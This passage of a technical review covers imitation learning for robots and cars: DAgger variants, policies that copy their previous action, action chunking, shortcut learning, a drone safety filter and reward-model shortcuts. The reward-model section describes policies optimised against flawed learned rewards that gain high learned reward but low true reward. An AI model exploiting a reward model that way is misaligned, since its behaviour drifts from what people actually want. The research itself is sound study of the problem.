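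A classifier needs only the equivalent of the new states and the expert's answers, because it doesn't affect its own later inputs.

### Reducing the expert's work

DAgger assumes the expert can give the right action for any state. This is easy for a computer program but can be hard for a person, for example when choosing a steering angle for a car that doesn't respond to their steering. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), ten people taught a robot to separate one object from a cluster, both by ordinary demonstration and by labelling the robot's own attempts afterwards. With 60 runs, policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time and those trained on the labels 40%. The labels were often inconsistent, and many were for situations a competent robot would never get into.

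Laskey and colleagues also compared the two approaches in 100 simulated grid worlds with a perfect expert. DAgger did better when the learner was a linear model. When the learner was a deep decision tree that could represent the expert, both approaches reached the expert's performance at the same rate, as expected in Spencer and colleagues' easy regime.

One way to get better labels is to let a human expert take over. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the learner drives until the expert judges the situation unsafe, takes the wheel and brings the car back to safety. Only the expert's actions during these recoveries go into the training data. The expert has full control throughout each recovery and feels how the car responds.

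Kelly and colleagues tested human takeover on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The cloned policy collided once and left the road six times, the DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the policy trained with human takeover did neither. They caution that the car drove too little to support firm conclusions. The method also requires a human who can recognise danger and react in time.

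*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that methods with human takeover tend to do well in practice, but that long stretches of expert control may take the system far from the states the policy would reach. This matters especially for copying. Suppose the human takes over a car stuck at a green light and drives for 100 frames. In the first frame, the previous action is the policy's braking and the correct action is throttle, so copying is wrong. From the second frame on, the previous action is the human's own, and copying is right until the human changes pedals. If the policy had stayed in control while the human labelled 100 frames, copying would have been wrong in all of them. A human who intervenes only in danger might not take over at all, because a stationary car can look safe.

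The robot can also decide when to ask for help. According to *Physical AI*, a method called ThriftyDAgger asks for help in states that are either new or risky. It identifies new states by training several policies and checking whether they disagree. It identifies risky states by estimating the chance of completing the task. If all the policies have learned to copy, they will all keep braking at the green light, so only the estimate of risk could prompt a request.

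*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) collects corrections without running the learner. It adds noise to the robot's commands while the expert demonstrates, so that the expert has to correct small errors. The noise should resemble the final policy's errors, which are unknown before training, the same circularity as with importance weights. DART estimates the noise from the errors of a policy trained on the demonstrations so far, scales it to a guess at the final policy's error, and collects more demonstrations.

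DART did as well as DAgger on four simulated robots. With the humanoid robot, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert. In a test with four human teachers, a real robot had to clear a path to a bottle in a crowded cupboard. It succeeded 79% of the time with DART and 49% with ordinary cloning. Doubling the scale of the noise reduced DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because the extra noise made demonstrating too difficult.

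Noise of this kind is a better remedy for drifting than for copying. If it disturbed each frame independently with a probability of 10%, the chance of ten disturbed frames in a row would be one in ten billion, so it would almost never keep a car stopped at a green light. The CARLA recordings in the keyframe tests had disturbances in 10% of the expert's actions, and the cloned policies still copied previous actions.

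Li and Zhang reduce the work by asking the expert about fewer states. Their variant of DAgger, Stagger, runs the current policy, asks the expert about one randomly chosen state from the run, and updates the policy immediately. They assume that the learner can represent the expert, as in the easy regime, but measure cost per label instead of per run. Interaction then has the better guarantee if an interactive label costs much less than R/μ recorded labels, where R is the highest possible total reward and μ is the most reward that a single mistake can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. For example, if R is 1,000 and μ is 10, an interactive label can cost several times as much as a recorded one, as long as it costs much less than 100 times as much.

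In tests on four simulated robots, Stagger matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, although the advantage was smaller on Ant and Hopper. When a car is stuck at a green light, asking for one label per run would save the expert from labelling 200 nearly identical frames. But a few such labels would have little effect on training among thousands of recorded frames in which copying the previous action was right, so an engineer might have to give them extra weight, as in keyframe weighting.

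## Are better data and offline tests enough?

Expert correction is expensive, so engineers would rather prevent copying with recordings alone, and detect it before a policy controls a car or a robot. The three views disagree first about whether they can. If copying is an ordinary shortcut, larger and more varied recordings should eventually expose it, just as pictures of cows on beaches expose a classifier's reliance on grass. If copying comes from feedback, an expert's recordings leave out the situations that matter most, and plain cloning is safe only when the learner can represent the expert's policy and has enough data. Robotics research since 2025 has strengthened the evidence for relying on recordings.

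### Long histories in newer policies

Many of the cloned policies in the older studies used regression, which outputs a single action. Diffusion policies, now common for robot arms, produce a sequence of actions by gradually removing random noise. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these policies also copy their previous actions. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before it, then divided its error on the expert's runs by its error on the policy's runs. A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are easier to predict this way than the expert's. By a similar calculation, the ratio for Wen and colleagues' clone in Ant was about 10.

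Regression policies with long histories again had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies had ratios roughly a tenth to a hundredth of the expert's, meaning their actions depended too little on their previous actions.

Torne and colleagues' Past-Token Prediction trains the policy to output its past actions along with its future ones, so the policy has to keep information about what it did. This is nearly the reverse of Wen and colleagues' adversary, which removes that information. When the policy acts, it can also generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose past actions best match the robot's actual ones. Raising the number of candidates from one to five improved success by about 5% on three difficult simulated tasks.

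On four real-robot tasks that require memory, such as moving exactly two scoops, policies with Past-Token Prediction succeeded 70% of the time on average. Policies without a history succeeded 15% of the time, and policies with a history but no Past-Token Prediction almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

These results show that a long history doesn't always lead to copying, but a low ratio is weak evidence that a policy never copies. Random jitter between successive actions also lowers the ratio. And because the ratio is averaged over whole runs, it could be low even if the policy copies at the few moments when the action should change.

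Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for more data in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*. They trained nearly 200 policies in simulation, with histories of up to 80 steps. In one task, the robot pushes a block to the centre of a table, moves away, and then pushes the block back to the side it came from. Although this requires memory, long-history policies did worse than short-history ones when trained on 24 demonstrations, and outperformed them only with 48 or more. When long-history policies managed to push the block back at all, they usually chose the correct side, so those trained on little data mostly failed because they couldn't push the block properly rather than because they couldn't remember where it came from.

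The network's design also mattered. The best design kept observations from different time steps separate and let the action generator attend to each one. A design that Torne and colleagues had used failed badly on several tasks, which may explain why long histories had looked so harmful.

For small datasets, Agarwal and colleagues varied the length of the history during training, much as history dropout does. Depending on the task, success rose to between 1.25 and 2 times that of the best policy trained with a fixed long history. However, they trained each policy only once and did not measure copying, so their results show that the penalty for a long history can shrink but do not explain why.

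Researchers also disagree about why Past-Token Prediction works. Torne and colleagues first train the image encoder on short histories and then freeze it, which they see as a way to save computation. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing the encoder contributed to success on most tasks, but Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, found that freezing it made policies that use a history substantially worse.

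### Predicting several actions at once

Most current robot policies use action chunking: they predict a sequence of future actions and carry out some or all of it before using a new observation. This can make copying the previous action less accurate on the recordings. Suppose a driver approaches a red light that is visible for 50 frames, up to and including the first frame of braking. A policy that predicts one action at a time and repeats the throttle is wrong in one of those frames, or 2%. If it has to predict 50 actions at each frame, repeating the throttle is wrong for 51% of the predicted actions, and the policy can do better only by using the light.

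Longer predictions help less when the car is waiting at a red light. An image of the light doesn't show when it will turn green, so a policy that relies on the light can't predict the start any earlier than one that copies its previous action. Only the frames after the change distinguish the two policies, and longer predictions don't make those frames any less rare.

Sobol Mark and colleagues tested the effect of chunking on a simulated arm that enters a seven-digit password, which requires the policy to remember how many buttons it has pressed. They trained one policy to predict 10 actions and another to predict 50, then trained a classifier to read the number of presses from each policy's internal features. The classifier worked well for both policies on new expert recordings. On the policies' own runs, its error was higher than on those recordings, by a factor of 7.2 for the 10-action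 policy and 2.9 for the 50-action policy. Training with 50 actions but carrying out only 10 still gave much better results than training with 10, so the benefit did not come only from making fewer decisions.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give a different explanation of why chunking helps policies that receive a single observation. In 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the demonstrator's current action was easier to predict from an observation 10 steps old than from the current one. A policy that chose one action at a time from an old observation matched or beat chunking on these tasks.

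In other settings, a fixed delay did not give the full benefit of chunking, and Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to implicit ensembling. A policy that predicts 20 actions has learned 20 relationships between an observation and a later action, and using a mixture of them makes it more robust. Choosing the delay at random at each step matched chunking in every setting they tried. They reject the idea that chunking works by improving the policy's internal features, but Sobol Mark and colleagues' results support it. Both could be right, because a policy that takes a history as input has more misleading features to learn.

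Giving the policy only older observations may make it harder to copy its previous action, because they don't show what it just did. But the policy then reacts late, which is unsafe in driving because it would respond to where a pedestrian was half a second ago.

### Variety that breaks a correlation

More recordings help only if they weaken the link between the shortcut and the right action. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied this problem in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many laboratories. Each laboratory tends to record a few tasks from a few camera positions. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three policies trained on the collection consistently reached for a Coke can instead, which is a task from a different part of the collection.

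Xing and colleagues derive a formula for how strongly a relevant factor u, such as the task, is tied to an irrelevant factor v, such as the camera position. For two datasets of equal weight that share no values of either factor, and in which u and v are independent within each dataset, the normalised mutual information is

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of both factors within both datasets, in bits. If each dataset has one task and one camera position, C is 0 and the camera position fully reveals the task. With two equally common tasks and two camera positions in each, C is 4 and the link falls to 0.5. Sharing tasks or camera positions between the datasets weakens it further.

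Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with two instructions, each recorded from a different camera position. The trained policy often followed the camera position and ignored the instruction. They then added recordings of a third object from both positions, which they call a bridge. The table shows how strongly the policy relied on the shortcut, and its success when they switched the camera positions.

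| Training data | Reliance on the shortcut | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Original recordings and a third object from both positions | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Original recordings and artificial views from the other position | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding variety to the data can also make performance worse. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. Success with new combinations of task and position fell to zero, because every new position became another clue to the task.

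A bridge against copying would show the same scene after different previous actions. For the car at the light, this means recordings in which the car is still standing several seconds after the light turned green. A driver could stage these by waiting on purpose, and the engineer could then delete the wait and keep the part where the car starts moving. Xing and colleagues did not test anything like this. Staging also works only for mistakes that someone has thought of, and ordinary driving, however varied, adds few such scenes because good drivers rarely create them.

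### When lower error means worse control

Researchers have long suspected that the puzzling results of behavioral cloning come from small or biased datasets. To test this, Park and Levine built OCBench, a set of 28 simulated robot-arm tasks. Like human demonstrators, its scripted experts stay close to a narrow set of paths, make movements that depend on earlier ones, and vary in strategy, speed and grip. The script picks random points for each phase of a task, joins them with smooth curves, and sometimes includes a mistake and a recovery. One graphics processor can generate up to 200,000 steps per second, enough to supply a policy with fresh data throughout training.

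More data can make a policy worse. Codevilla and colleagues had seen this in driving and attributed it to the mix of data. Park and Levine drew small and large datasets from the same source, with 10,000 and 50,000 demonstrations for one task and 10,000 and 30,000 for another. Policies trained on the larger datasets succeeded slightly but significantly less often, so the effect does not require a biased mixture. Using a network four times as large, with 540 million parameters, did not remove it.

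Park and Levine also compared policies that choose a new action at every step with policies that carry out chunks of 25 actions. Even with unlimited data, the step-by-step policies almost always failed on two basic tasks, while the chunked policies worked. Neither of two possible explanations seems sufficient alone. The first is accumulating errors, but a policy with randomly delayed observations also chose a new action at every step and did well, though not as well as the chunked policies. The second is that a step-by-step policy can't represent a plan that the expert made earlier, but when Park and Levine made the scripted expert replan at every step, the gap narrowed without closing.

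Park and Levine's tests with histories already counted against average validation error as a guide to control. Two further results do so too:

- Success kept rising after the validation loss had started to get worse. The squared error of the actions tracked success better, but it levelled off while success continued to improve.
- Multiplying the position inputs by 0.1 or 10 left the training and validation errors almost unchanged, although the inputs held the same information. Success differed greatly.

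In the last experiment, comparing the policy's actions with the expert's in states the policy itself had reached was a better guide. Like DAgger, this comparison requires running the policy and having an expert who can choose actions in those states.

Agarwal and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a simulated arm that places a square nut on a peg. With a small dataset and one of the weaker network designs, longer histories lowered training and validation loss, but the arm also succeeded less often. This result comes from a single training run for each history length.

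More driving data helped only up to a point in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026). A cloned policy reached its goal in 32% of its training scenes when trained on 100 scenes, 71% with 20,000 and 58% with 80,000. Results sometimes varied widely between runs, so the drop may reflect a plateau rather than a real decline. The gap in performance between training scenes and new ones had mostly closed by 20,000 scenes, so the remaining failures did not come from memorising particular scenes.

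### Why recordings can leave the answer open

Sobol Mark and colleagues tried to give the password policy ideal features by adding a training objective that made its image encoder predict the true number of buttons pressed, which is what the policy needs to remember. Accuracy improved on new expert recordings but fell from 86% to 18% on the policy's own runs, and success at the task fell from 56% to 19%.

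The encoder had apparently learned to count in a way that worked only for expert histories. For example, if experts press buttons at a steady pace, elapsed time predicts the count well, but it no longer does when a policy pauses. Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the main problem is coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and expert recordings contain only a narrow selection of them.

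Big Picture Policies is a remedy that still uses only recordings. It replaces the full history with a few images of important events, such as button presses. A vision-language model (a model that takes images and text) picks out these events. The policy therefore gets the same input whether the robot pressed a button on the first try or missed it twice first. On four real-robot tasks, success was 70% higher than with the best alternative. But someone has to define the events, and the method leaves out recent motion, which a driving policy may need to judge speed.

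*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) shows formally that, in a constructed family of two-action environments, any method that learns only from recordings must earn less than the best possible reward in at least one environment. Trying one informative action is enough to remove this loss. For example, if a recorded driver always takes the same road, the recordings would look the same whether the other road was faster or slower, but one trip on the other road would show which is faster.

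This limit concerns finding the best action, which is harder than matching the expert. Yu also confirms that cloning can match the expert under ideal conditions, so recordings don't make copying inevitable. But with only recordings, an engineer can't tell from average error alone whether a real policy has come close enough to those conditions.

### A closed-loop test for copying

More targeted offline tests can help, such as measuring the error on keyframes (a counterpart to worst-group accuracy) or freezing the history. But these tests check for a shortcut that the engineer already suspects, and they don't show what happens after the policy's first mistake.

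Zhou and colleagues built their driving benchmark to show this. They started with 3,888 recorded scenes and searched the lane map for other destinations the car could reach, which gave about 9,096 combinations of scene and destination. The recordings contain no correct answer for the new destinations, so the planner has to drive to them in a simulator.

The study compared three planners. The imitation planner predicts six possible paths from one second of past motion. For the new destinations, it follows whichever path ends nearest the goal. The reinforcement learning planner learns by trial and error, with rewards for progress and arrival and penalties for collisions, leaving the road and abrupt control. The joint planner learns from the same rewards but also receives the imitation planner's internal features as input. The table shows the outcomes as percentages of drives.

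| Planner | Destinations | Arrived | Collided | Left the road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Recorded | 51.0 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 32.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | Recorded | 4.4 | 33.9 | 56.0 | 5.7 |
| Joint | Recorded | 58.0 | 27.3 | 14.2 | 0.5 |
| Imitation | Varied | 30.8 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 44.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | Varied | 4.1 | 32.8 | 56.3 | 6.8 |
| Joint | Varied | 49.6 | 22.3 | 26.8 | 1.3 |

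Varying the destination lowered the imitation planner's arrival rate by 20 percentage points and the joint planner's by 8. We would expect this difference if the imitation planner mostly extends past motion. The joint planner almost never got stuck, but it collided or left the road in 49% of drives to varied destinations, compared with 25% for the imitation planner. Many drives that would have stalled seem to have ended in an accident instead.

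The benchmark measures more than copying. Zhou and colleagues count a drive as stuck whenever it ends without an arrival, a collision or a departure from the road, so the count includes cars that drive confidently to the wrong place. The joint planner also receives the destination as an input, whereas the imitation planner can only choose among paths it predicted without that input. Some failures also come from the simulated traffic. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the human drivers' recorded movements among simulated cars that could react, 17.6% of drives ended in a collision.

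### Reward models

Learned reward models fall between classifiers and policies. Developers use them to train chatbots. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model r learns to give the preferred response y_w a higher score than the rejected one y_l. Training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where x is the prompt and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. This is ordinary classification on a fixed dataset, and the model's scores don't affect which comparisons it sees. Feedback begins when developers train a chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

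The classification stage can produce ordinary shortcuts. If people usually prefer the longer response, the model may learn to reward length. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes such mistakes as causal confusion during reward learning. In its related example from the game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right, so a player trained by reinforcement learning can learn to run right instead of going for the coin.

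Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that irrelevant features, mistakes in the stated preferences and missing information about the state all made the errors of reward models worse. When they optimised a policy against a flawed reward model, the policy moved away from the kind of behaviour in the comparisons and achieved high learned reward but low true reward. A shortcut that barely reduces accuracy on recorded comparisons can therefore do much more damage once a policy is optimised against the model, because optimisation favours behaviour that the model overrates.

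The three researchers behind evidential alignment have also adapted invariance methods to reward models. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, call their method PRISM. It first measures possible shortcuts in each response. A program counts characters and the variety of words, and a language model rates qualities such as flattery from 0 to 10. Training then minimises

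−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − λ₁K) + λ₂R.

K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting K requires a larger difference in score when length or tone can't explain the preference, so these pairs count for slightly more. R, the correlation penalty, is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each shortcut feature. Since λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, K can raise a pair's influence by at most about a tenth, and R may well have a larger effect.

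PRISM reduced the correlations of reward with length, tone and flattery to nearly zero on the test set RM-Bench, where a standard reward model's scores were strongly correlated with length. Accuracy improved much less. PRISM scored 87.8 on the test set RewardBench, compared with 87.0 for the next best method, and 71.0 on RM-Bench, compared with 70.1. On RM-Bench's hardest level, it chose the better response only 46.9% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, compared with 53.0% for the best rival. Removing a correlation on average evidently doesn't ensure accuracy in the hardest cases. The language model also rated helpfulness, and penalising a reward for correlating with those ratings could remove something people want.

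In two tests, chatbots that used PRISM as the reward model had higher win rates against GPT-4 than those that used three other reward models. One test only picked the highest-scoring of eight responses, and the other trained the chatbot once on responses that the reward model had already ranked. Neither trained a chatbot over many rounds, in which it could learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, so the higher win rates are weak evidence about whether PRISM avoids the kind of failure that Tien and colleagues found under optimisation.

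## Does interaction remove the shortcut?

A policy trained on an expert's corrections may stop copying its previous action. Or it may keep copying wherever that worked in the recorded demonstrations, and learn separate recoveries for the situations where it got stuck.

Suppose a driving policy receives the last seven frames, repeats its previous action, and stays stopped at a green light until an expert labels the frames "throttle". It could fit the new labels by responding to the light in every frame. It could also fit nearly all of them by pressing the throttle when the car is stopped and all seven frames show green, and repeating its previous action otherwise. With the second rule, the car would start about half a second late at each light but still complete its drives. It would also keep accelerating if a pedestrian stepped out. Comparing DAgger with offline remedies by completed drives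 can't distinguish between these two rules.

### A drone that repeats its last command

Yeonseok Lee's drone study, *Aero-VPA*, does distinguish them, because Lee measured both success and copying for several remedies on one system. A simulated four-rotor drone must fly through a forest to between three and six waypoints. The policy receives the current image from a forward-facing depth camera, the direction and distance of the next waypoint, the drone's measured motion, and the last velocity command sent to the flight controller. It outputs velocity commands for the next 0.32 seconds. The expert is a planning program that knows where every tree stands. Lee recorded about 5.5 million frames from its flights in 200 forests and tested the policies in 36 others.

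On held-out recordings, the cloned policy's first velocity command had a median error of 0.02 metres per second. In flight, it completed none of its 60 missions, crashing in 51.7% of them and running out of time in the rest.

Lee found the cause with an input-swap test on 5,000 held-out expert frames. The test replaces one input in a frame with the same input from another frame and measures how far the policy's command moves. For comparison, the expert's commands in two such frames differ by a median of 1.13 m/s. Swapping the last command moved the policy's output by 0.85 m/s, to within 0.31 m/s of the correct command for the other frame. Swapping the image or the waypoint moved it by only 0.01 m/s, so the output barely depended on the trees or the destination. This doesn't hurt the policy's accuracy on the recordings, because the expert's next command there is usually within about 0.02 m/s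 of its last one.

Swapping depends less than freezing the history on knowing in advance which input to suspect, since an engineer can swap each input in turn and see which one controls the output. The same test would work on a cow classifier if the engineer swapped the backgrounds of two pictures.

Lee also cloned a policy that did not receive the last command. It copied the measured velocity instead, and swapping that input changed its output by 1.17 m/s. This policy completed no missions either.

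### Three rounds of correction

Lee then used DAgger with a safety supervisor. The policy flew until it came too close to an obstacle, dropped too low, strayed from the path, missed a waypoint or made no progress for five seconds. The expert then took over and returned control once the drone was back on track. The expert also labelled every state in the flight. Each round consisted of 201 flights, and Lee gave the new frames three times the weight of the original recordings.

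After the third round, Lee trained four policies with remedies for copying. Two received fewer inputs. The third used state dropout, which is similar to history dropout and hid the last command and the velocity in half of the training frames. The fourth used keyframe weighting. The table gives success on 180 test missions, or 60 for the cloned policies. The swap columns give the median change in the policy's command on expert frames, in metres per second.

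| Policy | Success | Swap last command | Swap velocity | Swap image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0% | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Cloning without last command | 0% | – | 1.17 | 0.03 |
| One DAgger round | 21.1% | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Two DAgger rounds | 12.8% | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Three rounds, without last command | 11.1% | – | 1.10 | not reported |
| Three rounds, without last command or velocity | 13.3% | – | – | 0.43 |
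| Three rounds, state dropout | 15.6% | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Three rounds, keyframe weights | 15.6% | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.03 |

Interaction clearly helped, since the first DAgger policy completed 12 of the 60 missions that both policies flew and the cloned policy completed none. But on expert frames, the DAgger policy copied its last command even more closely than the cloned policy did. After a swap, its output was within 0.15 m/s of the other frame's correct command, compared with 0.31 m/s for the cloned policy. A swap test on recordings can therefore detect copying, but it doesn't rank policies by how well they fly.

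A policy that only copied its last command would have stayed still when Lee set that command to zero, but the cloned policy output 0.57 m/s and the DAgger policy 1.42 m/s. The first DAgger policy also ran out of time in only 2.8% of its missions, compared with almost half for the cloned policy. These results suggest that the DAgger policy had learned to get moving again, like the driver who sets off late at a green light. However, 72.2% of its missions ended in a crash.

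The image mattered more on the states that the DAgger policy had reached. Exchanging it moved the output by a median of 0.17 m/s, and by at least 1.41 m/s in a tenth of the frames. So the policy copied on states that resembled the expert's recordings, and used the image in some of the states that copying had led to. It still copied to some extent even there. On states from the third round, exchanging the last command moved the outputs of the first and second DAgger policies by 1.38 and 1.19 m/s.

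Withholding both inputs ended direct copying on expert frames, and the policy's output then depended on the image and the waypoint. But this policy fitted the recordings badly, with a median error of 0.31 m/s, and it flew no better. It also still received some information about the last command through another network, which predicts the next image features from the current ones and the last command.

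The shortcut may persist partly because the original dataset is so large. If each flight lasts about a minute at 30 frames a second, one round adds about 360,000 frames. Even at triple weight, these count for only about a fifth as much as the 5.5 million recorded frames, in which copying the previous command is nearly perfect. The expert also flew about half of the first round, and during that time the previous command was again the expert's own.

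Lee trained each policy only once, so the differences between the DAgger policies are uncertain. The first policy succeeded in 29 missions where the second failed, and failed in 14 where the second succeeded. That difference is unlikely to come from the choice of missions alone, but another training run could reverse it. All the experiments were in simulation, with stationary trees and no wind. Lee tried state dropout and keyframe weighting only on top of three DAgger rounds, and the keyframe version also removed the triple weight on the DAgger frames, so the results don't show how either remedy, used alone, would compare with plain cloning or DAgger.

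### A safety filter in place of a cure

The largest improvement came from Lee's runtime filter, which leaves the policy unchanged. The filter has no learned parts and sits between the policy and the flight controller. It stores the position of each obstacle the camera detects, keeps it for 15 seconds, and removes the part of any command that would move the drone towards an obstacle too fast. It also limits sideways and backward speed outside the camera's view. If the drone comes within 0.45 metres of an obstacle, the filter sends it back along the path it just flew. After five seconds without progress, the filter turns the drone towards the next waypoint and moves it forward for a second, so that a policy that repeats its last command doesn't keep the drone at rest.

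With the filter, the first DAgger policy completed 52.2% of missions instead of 21.1%. Its crash rate fell from 72.2% to 22.2%, while the share of missions that ran out of time rose from 2.8% to 23.3%. The filter raised the success rate of all six DAgger policies by 30.0 to 34.4 percentage points. Lee had revised the filter after trying it on 36 of the test missions, but the first policy's success rate on the other 144 was almost the same, at 52.1%.

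Lee suspected that the filter helps by changing what the policy copies. The filter's corrected command becomes the policy's next "last command", so a policy that copies it would continue in the safer direction. The data don't support this as the main explanation, since the two policies that never received the last command gained just as much. Alternatively, the filter may be making most of the control decisions that matter. Lee has not yet combined it with a simple controller that heads straight for the waypoint, so it is unclear how much the learned policy contributes to the 52.2%.

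### A correction that cancels the policy

The drone's shortcut came from the original recordings, but Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe one that arises in the correction data. They leave a large pretrained robot policy, the base model, unchanged and train a small network to add a correction to its actions. A human operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, and the training label is the difference between the operator's action and the action the base model would have taken.

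Guo and colleagues prove that showing the small network the action it is supposed to correct defeats the purpose. Let b be the base action, h the operator's action, and x the camera images and robot state.

1. The small network outputs a correction Δ(b, x), and the robot carries out the sum, f(b, x) = b + Δ(b, x).
2. The label is h − b, so the network's error on an example is Δ(b, x) − (h − b).
3. Rearranging the terms gives b + Δ(b, x) − h, which is f(b, x) − h. This is exactly the error of a complete policy f trained to imitate the operator directly.
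4. Any complete policy f(b, x) can also be turned into a correction, Δ = f − b, because the network receives b and can subtract it.

The two training problems therefore have the same solutions. If the operator moves a plug 2 mm to the right from a position where the base model outputs a move of 3 mm to the left, the label is +5, counting right as positive. On another attempt from the same position, the base model outputs a move of 1 mm to the left, and the label is +3. A network that sees the base action b can fit both labels with the rule 2 − b, which cancels the base action and supplies the operator's 2 mm itself.

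The small network therefore has to learn the operator's whole action from the images, in situations where a far larger model has just failed. More takeovers don't change this, because the equality holds for every example. The extra data could still help the network learn the whole action, as it might for any cloned policy, but the base model would then contribute nothing.

Guo and colleagues solve this by withholding the base action and giving the network only the length of the base model's planned step. They tested the method on a real robot arm inserting three kinds of plug into a power strip, with ten attempts per plug. Each interactive method used two hours of human work.

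| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model retrained on takeovers (HG-DAgger) | 20.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with human help | 3.3% |
| Correction network without the base action | 53.3% |

The gain over HG-DAgger could have several causes, because the new method also updates the network after every takeover and adjusts its labels for the operator's slower pace. A separate test in simulation isolates the effect of withholding the base action from the correction network. When the robot had to place a soft pad on a target, the base model succeeded 57.5% of the time and the full method 95.0%. Giving the correction network the base action reduced success to 40.0%, below the uncorrected base model. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered above the target and moved slightly back and forth until time ran out.

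The theorem doesn't fully explain why withholding the base action works. If the base model always gives the same action for the same images and state, and the small network receives both, then b is a function of x. The same proof therefore applies, and a sufficiently powerful network could still cancel the base action. Withholding probably works in practice because a small network can easily copy a number from its input but can't reconstruct a large model's output from images. This may also explain why withholding the last command failed on the drone, where the policy switched to the measured velocity, an easy substitute.

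### Corrections compared with more demonstrations

Neither study shows that interaction is a poor use of an expert's time. The fairest test compares the expert's corrections with extra demonstrations that take equally long, and recent tests of this kind favour corrections.

In *MoE-DAgger*, Heo, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a real robot arm push a cube along the lower or upper shelf of a fixture, withdraw and return. They trained the first policy for each shelf on 30 demonstrations. They then added about two minutes of human control per shelf, used it in different ways, and tested each resulting policy 50 times.

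| Use of the extra human time | Success, lower shelf | Success, upper shelf |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 48% |
| More full demonstrations | 58% | 46% |
| Takeover in a randomly chosen phase | 62% | 60% |
| Takeover when the human judged it necessary | 72% | 68% |
| Takeover when successive predictions disagreed | 82% | 72% |
| MoE-DAgger | 84% | 78% |

MoE-DAgger's policy blends five action predictors, one for each phase of the task. An even blend indicates uncertainty, but this is normal while the robot passes from one phase to the next, so the method does not trigger a request for help then. It does so if the uncertainty lasts too long, if it involves phases that are not adjacent, or if the blend moves back to an earlier phase. A version that triggered a request whenever the blend was uncertain reached 62%, little better than the 52% from extra demonstrations, so the timing of the corrections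 mattered a great deal.

Heo and colleagues collected only one set of corrections for each method, and their measure of human time excludes time spent watching the robot. The difference between MoE-DAgger and the method based on disagreement is within the margin of error. But cloned policies with extra demonstrations collided in 10% and 18% of runs, while the MoE-DAgger policies never collided.

Two other robot studies had similar results. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with DAgger corrections succeeded more often than policies trained on demonstrations alone across the four tasks where a human could take over. Both kinds of policy were trained on the same total number of episodes, either 250 or 300. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) includes a stronger offline baseline, in which people first watched the policy fail and then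 recorded new demonstrations from similar starting positions. Small corrections made while the policy was running, combined with a correction network, still gave better results on both tasks.

These studies measured success and did not test for copying. Heo and colleagues' policies received recent images and joint speeds, so they could have copied, but the improvement could equally have come from better recoveries.

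Policies trained on corrections can even learn to make recovery movements when nothing has gone wrong. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared corrections that began once an operator saw the robot going wrong with corrections made in advance, using a headset that showed the operator the path the robot was about to take. Policies trained on the first kind often made these unneeded movements, roughly ten times as often as policies trained on the second. The researchers counted the movements only in successful runs, so they would not show up in success rates alone.

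Their method also uses the corrections differently. While the human is in control, the policy continues to predict what it would have done. Training then compares the two action sequences from the same state, using a loss of the same form as the one for reward models:

−log σ(β[ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)]).

A⁺ is what the robot did during the correction, A⁻ is the policy's rejected prediction, ℓ is the usual imitation error, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the policy fits the correction better than its own rejected prediction. A copying policy's rejected prediction would often repeat its last action, so this loss might penalize the shortcut more directly than cloning the correction does, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this.

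With the same advance corrections, policies trained with the comparison loss succeeded more often than cloned policies at folding a towel (68% versus 40%) and at a cooking task (52% versus 28%), and the two did equally well at picking up a banana. But when only two of the five correction runs were advance corrections and three were the other kind, the comparison loss's success rate fell to 20% or less on all four tasks, while cloning did better with the mixture than with either kind alone.

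### Which assumptions failed?

DAgger's guarantee limits the loss of the best policy from all the rounds, but doesn't ensure that any policy will stop copying. The drop from 21.1% to 12.8% after Lee's second round is consistent with this guarantee, since an engineer would keep the first policy.

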